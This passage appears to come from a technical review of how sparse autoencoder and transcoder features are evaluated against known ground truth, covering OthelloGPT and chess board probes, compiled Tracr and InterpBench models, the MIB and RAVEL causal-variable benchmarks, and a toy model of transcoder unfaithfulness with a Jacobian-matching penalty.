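One objection was that Huben's OthelloGPT might have learned a worse representation of the board than the original model, since it got about 5% of its moves wrong, compared with 0.01% for the original. But a group that included Andy Arditi had trained SAEs of several widths on the original model, also at layer 6, and reported extremely similar results. Another commenter thought Huben's SAEs had been trained on too little data, which is plausible because they used about 21 million activations, counting repeats, while later SAEs for the same task used 300 million.

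The cutoff is a more serious problem, although Huben himself called it somewhat arbitrary. Consider a latent that is never active without the property but is active on only a share s of the positions that have it. It beats the negatives on those positions and ties at zero on the rest, so its AUROC is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

A latent that is always right when it fires has to fire on 80% of the cases to score 0.9. One that fires on only 40% scores 0.7, and Huben counts it as a failure.

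### Why an SAE might learn combinations

Joseph Bloom, another commenter, argued that we should expect many latents like that because a sparsity penalty favors latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" over a latent for A, even if the model itself represents A.

Let A mean "my disc is on d3" and B mean "my disc is on d4". When A and B both hold, separate latents for the two squares have values that add up to 2, while a single latent for the pair needs a value of only about 1.41. This is the same saving as in the absorption example, and it holds for every other combination of states. Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but here the two squares can be independent.

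The width of the dictionary limits how many combinations of squares can have their own latents. Each square has three states, so ten squares need 30 latents if each latent represents one state of one square, but 59,049 if each represents a full combination. The best candidates are combinations that occur often. Logan Riggs suggested that runs of same-colored discs might be one such pattern, and Huben had found a latent that was active when five squares in a row, f2 to f6, were all white.

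If Bloom is right that the SAE has split each square's state among several combinations, several latents together should classify the square well even though none does so alone. Huben agreed that someone should test this. He added that the failure of single latents would still matter, because someone using an SAE to look for a particular human concept in a model could find many interpretable latents and still miss the concept. Such splitting would resemble the over-splitting of name order in the IOI task, though in that task nobody could say what the separate latents had in common.

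### Coverage and board reconstruction

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced two scores that separate these possibilities. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model learned from the text of 16 million human games, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. They trained all the SAEs on the residual stream after layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents in each.

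The properties to find were the 128 combinations of square and owner in Othello and the 768 combinations of square and piece in chess. Empty squares were excluded, so the nine latents that passed Huben's test would not have counted here. The researchers treated a latent as "on" when its value exceeded some fraction of its maximum. They tried fractions from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best.

Coverage is close in spirit to Huben's test. For each property, take the latent with the highest F1 score, then average these scores over all the properties:

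coverage = average over properties g of [ max over latents i of F1(i, g) ]

Board reconstruction lets latents work together:

1. On 1,000 games, find every property that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. A latent can have several such properties or none.
2. On 1,000 other games, mark a property as present whenever at least one of its latents is on.
3. Compute the F1 score of the resulting board against the true board, and average over positions.

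Suppose that in 1,000 positions, the player to move has a disc on d3 in 400. An SAE has three latents that are active only when this is true:

| Latent | Positions where it is on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3 and c3 both mine | 120 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| d3 mine, e4 theirs | 140 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| d3 mine, d2 empty | 160 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| At least one of the three | 340 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

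Because the latents overlap, at least one of them is on in 340 positions, not 420. The coverage score for this square is 0.57, the score of the best single latent. Its board reconstruction score is 0.92, because the rule marks the disc as present whenever any of the three is on. All three latents fail in Huben's count.

Real latents are less clear-cut. When one latent in the chess model is active at all, White has a knight on f3 98% of the time and Black has a bishop on g4 79% of the time. When the latent exceeds half its maximum, the bishop is on g4 98% of the time, so at this higher threshold the latent helps to locate both pieces.

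These are the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained:

| Score | SAE, model with random weights | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores match Bloom's prediction. Most of the information about the board is spread across many latents. The researchers also confirm that many latents in the chess SAEs represent configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. The random-weights model scores close to zero on reconstruction, so this test detects something the model learned, unlike several of the standard tests on language models.

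Coverage in Othello looks low partly because of an arithmetic error in the evaluation code. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used the same code in *From States to Dynamics* and found that it leaves out the empty squares but still divides by 192 properties instead of 128, so a perfect dictionary would score only 0.667. They left their own scores uncorrected so that readers could compare them with the earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier scores contain the same error and that the 0.52 in the table should be about 0.78. The random-weights model's 0.27 would become 0.41, roughly what a latent that is always active would get. Averaged over a game, a given square holds the mover's disc about 27% of the time, so such a latent would have a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.42.

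Even with that correction, Huben's result taken alone suggests that SAEs miss nearly all of the board, while the reconstruction scores taken alone suggest that they capture nearly all of it. Better training accounts for some of the difference, but much of it comes from differences in the scoring criteria. Huben required one latent per property with high recall, whereas board reconstruction requires high precision and gets its recall by pooling latents. Both criteria are reasonable, because an experimenter who wants to move one disc by editing one latent needs high coverage, while high reconstruction is enough for one who only wants to read the board.

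High reconstruction is weaker evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features. The rule uses labels from 1,000 games to decide what each latent means, and it would work just as well with a dictionary of common patterns that the model never treats as units. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that there are other reasonable ways to combine latents, and using one of them might change the results.

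### What p-annealing changed

Karvonen and colleagues developed these scores to compare training methods, including one of their own. Their method, p-annealing, replaces the summed penalty with

λ × (z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + …)

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, two latents with a value of 1 cost the same as one latent with a value of 2. At p = 0.2, the pair still costs 2 but the single latent costs only about 1.15, so the penalty is much closer to a count of active latents and does less to shrink their values. Training starts at p = 1 because with a low p from the beginning, it tends to get stuck in poor solutions.

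By the usual measures, p-annealing made standard SAEs about as good as gated ones, which need 50% more computation each time they run. The board scores also showed clear improvements. They were higher for SAEs with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, a difference that didn't appear in plots of L0 against the model's performance with its activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction.

The improvement in coverage from p-annealing is a little surprising, because lowering p strengthens the incentive to merge squares into one latent. In the example with d3 and d4, replacing two latents with one lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41 at p = 1, but from 2 to 1.07 at p = 0.2. p-annealing must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by reducing shrinkage.

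The choice of architecture still matters. When Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE on OthelloGPT, all with 8,192 latents and L0 between 184 and 260, reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Researchers now also use board properties to choose SAEs for other work. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which studies a chess model that imitates human players of different strengths, checked its dictionaries against 93 board properties because a low reconstruction loss doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything about chess. The researchers kept these properties separate from the concepts they later studied.

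### When the model is at fault

Chess also has properties that depend on several pieces at once, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. The program can label them perfectly, but the model may not represent them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared the SAEs with linear probes and with a random-weights model on each property:

| Property of the player to move | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction, random weights |
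|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The SAEs clearly fail on "can give check", since a linear probe detects it and they mostly don't. The probe also does badly on forks, so the model may represent them nonlinearly or not at all, and the SAEs' low scores don't show which. The SAEs' success on queens is only weak evidence that they found something the model learned, because an SAE trained on the untrained model does almost as well. Most players still have a queen early in the game and many have lost it later, so the move number helps predict whether a player has one.

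"Can give check" also reverses the usual order of the two scores. One latent has an F1 of 0.54 for it, but few latents reach the required precision of 0.95, so the reconstruction rule has few to combine. The rule works better with many narrow, reliable latents than with a few broad, unreliable ones.

Pieces that haven't moved cause a similar problem to the queens. An SAE at layer 1 of the chess model, where probes find very little of the board, got a reconstruction score of 0.52 with pieces on their starting squares included and 0.01 without them. Most pieces are still where they began early in a game, and how far along the text is shows that it is early. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a score needs a control for information in the surface of the input, as well as a check that the model represents the property at all. All the chess piece scores above leave out pieces on their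 starting squares.

### From one layer to the next

Huben's later runs had already suggested that the middle layers contain more latents for single squares than the late ones. Du, Hong and colleagues trained SAEs on each of the eight layers of an OthelloGPT in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (January 2025). They collected the latents that best classified squares, using ten random starts and a looser AUROC cutoff of 0.7. In layer 1, these latents concentrated on corners and edges. In layers 2 to 4, more of them concerned the center, where discs change color often. Linear probes, by contrast, became more accurate with depth.

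Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs give a more robust picture than probes, but they used a different measure for each method. They counted SAE latents that were good at classifying a square, whereas for the probes they counted MLP neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction. The two maps would probably look different even if both methods had found the same features.

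They also looked for latents that represent stability, meaning that a disc can't change color for the rest of the game. The best one they list scored 0.95, for a corner. But a corner disc is always stable, so a latent that only detects whether the corner is occupied would get a perfect score. The researchers suspect that their stability latents might be made up of simpler features, since the results varied between random starts.

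Zhang's study of 6 × 6 Othello allows for latents that represent combinations of features. Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and an SAE for the residual stream after each layer, then tried to use a decision tree to predict when each latent is active. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is there an opponent's disc on square 8?" and "was square 16 ever played?" Zhang supplied about 700 questions and allowed up to ten in a row. A latent for "A and B" can therefore get a perfect score, which it can't in a test of single squares.

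| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang emphasizes the fall from 58.1% to 1.8%, but that fall depends heavily on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.90, the share for transcoders falls until layer 3 and then rises, while the share for SAEs stays fairly level until the last layer. Latents in late layers can evidently still be described, but their descriptions are longer and slightly wrong. Zhang notes that many of the trees for layer 5 are too deep for a person to understand.

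The scores may also overstate how well the trees perform. Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a latent was active and inactive. If the test samples were balanced too, a tree that is right on 99% of active positions and 99% of inactive ones would have an F1 of 0.99. But if the latent is active on only 1% of positions in actual play, half of the same tree's positive predictions there would be wrong, and its F1 would be 0.66.

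Many of the simplest latents describe the game's history. One in layer 0 is active until somebody plays on square 22 or 27. Ownership of a square appears in later layers, where it is again spread over several latents. Zhang set nine transcoder latents in layer 4 to zero to make the model act as if the opponent had no disc on square 8. The probability of a move that this disc made illegal rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while removing an unrelated latent had no such effect. This shows that the model's output depends on these latents, at least in the one game Zhang used for all the interventions.

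Zhang trained the transcoders and SAEs only on the model's final predictions and on sparsity, with no term for matching the activations they replace. With one of them in place, the model still predicts legal moves 99.3–99.6% of the time, and Zhang argues that any latents that are hard to describe must therefore reflect the model's own representations and not poor training. This doesn't follow, because a transcoder trained this way can send later layers something quite different from the MLP layer's output and still produce the right moves. Its accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that it is mechanistically faithful.

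### Tracing a flipped disc

A more direct check is whether latents can explain a step that the rules require. To update the board, a model has to detect that a disc has been trapped, which depends on at least three squares in a line. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced this step in a small, six-layer Othello model. They trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer and worked backward from one latent to the earlier latents that activated it.

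The MLP layers were difficult to handle because these dictionaries weren't transcoders. He and colleagues fixed the ratio of each neuron's activation to its pre-activation at its value on the current input. This makes the layer linear, so each earlier latent contributes a separate term to a sum.

They started from a latent in MLP layer 1 (counting from zero) that was active when White had just captured a disc. The three largest contributions came from latents in attention layer 0, one for each of the last three moves, which had been played in a line. The attention heads had added information about whose disc each one was. The MLP layer then acted as an "and" gate, combining the sequence white, black, white into a representation of the middle disc as White's. This fits the rules of the game and a circuit analysis of the larger OthelloGPT by Jennifer Lin and colleagues. According to Cao and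 colleagues, that analysis found a neuron in MLP layer 1 that fires after such a move and changes the represented color of the captured disc.

In another example, the most active latent in attention layer 2 represented the state of six squares. Its three largest contributions came from three different moves, and each explained some of the squares. The dictionary had again learned a combination, but this time the trace could separate it into its parts. But these three contributions made up only a small part of the latent's activation. Most of the others had the same or nearly the same meaning, which He and colleagues attributed to redundant latents.

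They also compared their method with patching. For each of 180 MLP latents, they used both methods to list the five most important earlier latents. The number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about four shared latents out of five.

The method works less well for an "or". Suppose a neuron is active only when neither A nor B is present, and its activation lowers the layer's output. When A appears, the neuron switches off and the output rises, but an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the sum, so the method attributes the rise to a constant instead of A. He et al. suspect that this happened with one latent in layer 4. Noising also works less well on such gates. A move in Othello is legal if it traps discs in any one of eight directions, which is also an "or", so both methods may work poorly at the point where the model turns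 its board into a choice of moves.

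## Compiled transformers and benchmark tasks with known causal variables

The rules of Othello determine what is on the board, but not how a model computes it. Researchers can know the computation as well if they write it first and then build a transformer that carries it out.

### Programs turned into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler implements operations on each position separately as MLP layers, and operations that select other positions and average over them as attention heads.

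Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, it works like this:

| Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP layer computes the first row, and an attention head averages it over all positions up to the current one. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input and the other two hold one variable each, so any claimed latent or circuit can be checked against an exact answer.

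Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. Tracr keeps all variables at right angles, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo, and most of the weights are zero. The weights are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) could train another network to recover the programs from them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, they report that this network reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and that more than 70% of its outputs were equivalent to the original program. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method rather than full validation.

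They also tried to add superposition by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a trained matrix, keeping all other weights fixed. The "x" counter needed only six dimensions. With eight, it kept mostly separate dimensions for the variables it needed, dropped the tokens a, b and c, and stored positions along overlapping directions. This looks like an ideal test for an SAE because the network uses known features that are in superposition.

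Compression can change the computation. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original uses a separate dimension for each position a token might move to, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. An SAE that found this number would describe the compressed network correctly but be marked wrong when scored against the program.

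### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, get more natural weights by training a new transformer to imitate a compiled one. They assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer, then train for three things at once:

- The network gives the right answers.
- If they replace an assigned component's activation with its activation on another input, the output changes just as the program's output would.
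- If they do the same to an unassigned component, the answer stays the same.

The last requirement is their addition to an earlier method. Without it, unassigned components still affected the output even in networks that passed the other two tests perfectly, so the supposedly known circuit was incomplete.

InterpBench contains 85 networks based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, but each network is tiny and does only one task. Their gradients are also unusually small, which may handicap methods that rely on gradients. This is possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test. There is also some doubt about the circuits, because setting unassigned components to zero has an effect, although replacing them with their averages does not.

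Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on these networks, because a network with a single small task has too few features to show superposition. The networks also provide only partial ground truth for latents. Training ties each variable to a whole head or layer, so researchers know which head or layer holds the variable but not which direction represents it. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning variables to subspaces in future versions.

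On InterpBench, the automated circuit-finding method ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, although the two had looked about equally good on circuits found by hand. ACDC tests each connection by removing it and keeps those whose removal matters, while subnetwork probing learns a mask over the whole network.

Patching can also fail badly when the circuit is known. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network for IOI and ranked its connections by several methods. Patching each connection individually gave an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking, while the best gradient-based approximation reached 0.81. They suggest that they used too few examples for exact patching, which is slow, and that the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many together.

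### Finding heads from SAE codes

SAEs can also help to find circuits. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads in a circuit without ablating anything:

1. They wrote 250 positive examples of a task and 250 negative ones, which look similar but have no correct answer. In the negative IOI examples, a third person gives the object away, so neither of the first two names appears twice.
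2. They averaged each head's output over all positions in the text and trained one small SAE on the outputs of all heads, using only ten examples.
3. For each head and example, they kept only the number of the most active latent, which they call a code.
4. They counted the codes that a head used on positive examples but never on negative ones. Heads with many such codes were predicted to belong to the circuit.

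Suppose a head uses codes 3, 17, 42 and 58 on positive examples and codes 3 and 9 on negative ones. Codes 17, 42 and 58 appear only on the positive examples, which suggests that the head does something there that it doesn't do on the negative ones.

O'Neill and Bui compared their predictions with hand-made circuits for IOI, the greater-than task and a docstring task, in which a small model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing attention heads in the circuit from the rest. O'Neill and Bui's results use the same settings on every task, while the results for each of the other methods are from the better of two ablation types. Head importance scoring is a gradient-based method.

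| Task | ACDC | Head importance scoring | Subnetwork probing | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, heads | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.853 |
| Greater-than, heads | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Docstring, heads | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| IOI, edges | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.840 |
| Greater-than, edges | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.856 |
| Docstring, edges | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.914 |

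O'Neill and Bui say their method leads except on docstring edges. But with these fixed settings, it also trails on docstring heads. Tuning it for each task puts it narrowly ahead on both. Its big advantage is speed, as it takes seconds while ACDC can take hours. It also found the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which ACDC had missed at reasonable thresholds.

The edge results are hard to interpret because O'Neill and Bui's method produces a list of heads, while ACDC tests connections. Their method counts pairs of codes that occur together only on positive examples, then uses the pairs to score heads.

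It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes. O'Neill and Bui tried measuring, without the SAE, how far each head's average output differs between positive and negative examples. With about 500 examples, this reached an AUROC of roughly 0.80–0.85 on IOI and greater-than, close to the SAE's scores, though on the docstring task it did worse as they added examples. Much of the method's success may therefore come from well-chosen negative examples.

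On four compiled Tracr programs, the method achieved an AUROC of 1.0. However, a compiled transformer has only one task, so no input can switch its circuit off. O'Neill and Bui made negative examples by setting the true components' activations to zero and adding random noise to those of the unused components. This builds into the data which components are in the circuit, because only the true components are active on positive examples and inactive on negative ones. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that this makes the test easy.

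None of these tests checks whether a latent represents a variable that the circuit computes. A head could have many unique codes even if every code mixed several variables. One exploratory result suggests this is a real concern. When O'Neill and Bui trained an SAE on greater-than prompts, its activations separated the centuries almost perfectly but represented the two-digit years much less clearly, even though the model has to compare the years.

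### Scoring a claim about a variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, tests whether latents capture particular variables. Researchers first write down an algorithm that the model might use, then say which parts of an activation vector hold one of its variables.

One of the algorithms is ordinary addition with carrying. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we copy that 0 into the first sum, the algorithm answers 32. The researchers then run the language model on both sums and copy only the parts that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. The claim passes on this pair if the model also answers 32. The score is the percentage of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree.

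Mueller and colleagues compare five choices of which parts of a vector to copy. The first and simplest is the whole vector. The second is a subset of its dimensions, which they call neurons, although these are coordinates of the residual stream and not units of an MLP layer. The third and fourth are principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and latents from publicly available SAEs. For the second, third and fourth, they use labeled examples to train a mask that selects which parts to copy, optimizing the score directly. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the same kind of labels to learn the directions themselves, so it finds a supervised subspace.

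These are the average scores over all layers of Gemma-2-2B. The multiple-choice tasks are simple questions about colors and school-level science questions. The algorithm for both finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter.

| Variable | Supervised subspace | Dimensions | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color question, position | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
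| Color question, letter | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
| Science question, position | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Science question, letter | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

SAE latents do worse than plain dimensions in every row, and also do worse in Llama-3.1-8B. The carry is the only variable where the low SAE score is weak evidence about SAEs, because every method is at chance on it in Gemma. The model may not use a carry at all, or may represent it nonlinearly.

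The benchmark also includes IOI in GPT-2 small, but has no SAE entry for it. The best match at the level of whole heads assigned the position signal to three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.6) and the name signal to the fourth (8.10), which adds a detail to the hand-made circuit.

### Editing one fact about a city

The three city variables come from *RAVEL* (2024), the dataset used in the editing test that tries to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask to select which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

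A method can score 0.5 on this test without separating the attributes at all. Copying everything changes every attribute, so it ideally scores 1 for changing the target attribute and 0 for leaving the others alone. Copying nothing reverses those two scores, so the average is 0.5 in both cases.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports RAVEL scores between 0.495 and 0.500 for SAEs trained on very different amounts of data. An SAE that couldn't separate the attributes at all would get the same scores, so their stability isn't evidence that a small amount of data is enough. Those SAEs had more than a thousand latents active at once. The fully trained SAE of Korznikov and colleagues, with an L0 of 160, scored 0.72.

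MIB balances its city prompts similarly, so its scores also have a floor of about 50. For a city's country, SAE latents score 49, the same as copying the whole vector. Even in the best layer, they score 56, compared with 57 for the whole vector and 67 for the supervised subspace.

### Later entries

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported the results of an open competition on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler one raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continents and from 58 to 70 for countries, but didn't raise it for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't have. Both entries were supervised, so they widened the gap between SAEs and the best methods.

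*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a center and ten directions of variation around it. The method learns these from unlabeled text and uses labels only afterwards, when a mask selects which parts to copy. It beat large SAEs, did better than masked dimensions on five of eight tasks, and often came close to DAS. The poor results for SAEs therefore can't be due only to training without labels. Single global directions may be the wrong units for representing some of these variables.

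### Whether the comparison is fair

DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it trains its directions to maximize the score the benchmark reports, though on different examples. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations on general text, without training on the task.

DAS can also choose directions that a mask can't. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores variable v along (1, 1) and variable w along (1, −1). Copying only the first dimension moves v halfway to its new value and adds half of any change in w. Copying both dimensions changes both variables completely. DAS can copy along (1, 1) and change v alone. A mask over SAE latents could do the same only if the SAE had already learned those two directions.

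*RAVEL* points out another handicap of SAEs, which is that their reconstructions lose part of the activation vector. The larger this error, the less the result reflects the original model. DAS and principal components avoid this problem because they only rotate the vector, so it can be recovered exactly.

Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a "skyline", an upper reference for unsupervised methods, so its lead does not show that SAEs failed. The comparison with plain dimensions is much more damaging to SAEs, because SAE features and dimensions get the same labels and the same kind of mask, and nobody trained the dimensions to be meaningful.

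Even that comparison may favor dimensions somewhat, because an SAE has many more latents than the model has dimensions, so its mask has more to learn from the same examples. On the color questions, which have only 110 training examples, SAE latents trail by 11 or 12 points on Gemma. The gap is similar on the science questions, at 9 and 12 points, even though they have 2,251 examples. It is only 1 to 4 points on the city data, which has 100,000. More labels might therefore help, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

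The score also doesn't depend on how many parts the mask selects. If one method needs three latents and another needs 300 dimensions to move the same variable equally well, both get the same score, although the three latents would be far easier to study. Makelov and colleagues' IOI test measures this difference directly because it limits how many latents an edit may change.

Finally, MIB gives every method the variable in advance, so it doesn't test whether a method can discover one. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) cites the view that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts, despite their weaknesses in steering and circuit analysis. For example, SAE latents suggested that the IOI position signal depends on the word "and", which the hand analysis had missed. DAS couldn't have revealed this, because it needs labels for a variable that someone has already thought of.

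## Two toy networks whose transcoders learned a different mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs through steps that the layer doesn't take. The narrow latents for the greater-than task may be an example, but nobody knows GPT-2's real steps well enough to tell. Researchers do know the real steps in two toy networks, because they chose the mechanism themselves. Transcoders trained on these networks learned a different mechanism, which incurred a lower sparsity penalty than the real one.

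Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, says he underestimated how much changed when the field moved from SAEs to transcoders. A poorly chosen set of SAE latents can make a network's computation hard to follow, but a transcoder can misrepresent it. The transcoder's mechanism can't differ very much from the network's, since it replaces one layer at a time and has to match the true result after each. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But his example shows that a transcoder can still learn a different mechanism within a single layer.

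### A memorized data point

Olah's network has one layer, which computes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Every dimension has its own pair of neurons, and the dimensions don't affect each other. The inputs are sparse. Each dimension has a set probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise 0.

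A transcoder trained on this layer learned almost exactly the network's own neurons, with one latent for each. Olah penalized the tanh of each latent's activity instead of the activity itself. Tanh rises quickly and then levels off at 1, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active latents. With the ordinary penalty on the sum of activities, the transcoder used its spare latents for duplicates, and the result was messier.

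Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical. The repeated point was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which the network treats like any other input. The transcoder, however, learned a latent that recognizes p and writes p:

p × ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With w = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has a value of 1 on p and 0 whenever the first three inputs add up to 2 or less. The latents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ changed as well, so that they no longer fired on p. One way to do this is to replace ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which still equals x₁ when x₁ is the only positive input and the other two are 0. With these example weights, the two mechanisms compare as follows on the first three dimensions:

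| | Network's mechanism | Mechanism with a latent for p |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on p | 3 | 1 |
| Output on p | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output on (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Output on (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With the latent for p, the transcoder has two fewer active latents on every twentieth input, but it does worse on some ordinary inputs. The example latents get (0.5, 0.5, 0) wrong, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) also fires when x₂ is negative and the other two are 0. On (0, −0.5, 0) it gives 0.5, where ReLU(x₁) gives 0. Such cases become rarer as the ordinary inputs get sparser. If they are rare enough compared with p, using these latents lowers the transcoder's loss.

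To see when such latents form, Olah scored each latent by how far its output on p extends in the direction of p, minus its largest output along any one of the three dimensions. A latent that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while one that writes (1, 0, 0) gets a negative score, which counts as zero. When he varied the share of repeated inputs and the weight of the sparsity penalty, the total score depended on their product. This makes sense because the average saving is the share of inputs that are p, times the penalty for an active latent, times the two latents saved.

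A latent like this can be correct, because language models do memorize some texts and a faithful transcoder should have latents for them. But an analyst who finds a latent that fires on one often-repeated passage can't tell from its activations whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Comparing Jacobians

The two mechanisms agree on p but respond differently to small changes around it. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, the network's output becomes (1.01, 1, 1), while the latent for p gives (1.01, 1.01, 1.01). The Jacobian collects all such responses in one matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. These are the two Jacobians at p, again for the first three dimensions and with w = 1:

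| | Network, x₁ | Network, x₂ | Network, x₃ | Transcoder, x₁ | Transcoder, x₂ | Transcoder, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the network, each output depends on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends equally on all three.

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to describe a layer's mechanism. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer does or its Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights, so comparing Jacobians across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

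He therefore added the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing it directly in a language model would take far too much compute, because each Jacobian for a layer with 2,304 dimensions has more than five million entries, and there is a new one for every token. Olah's shortcut is to draw a random vector v and compare only the products J(MLP)v and J(transcoder)v, which backpropagation can compute efficiently.

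The estimate is right on average if the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take v = (1, 1, −1). The network's Jacobian leaves it unchanged and the transcoder's turns it into (1, 1, 1), so the squared difference is 4. For v = (1, 1, 1), the results are (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3), and the squared difference is 12. Of the eight vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1, six give 4 and two give 12, so the average is 6.

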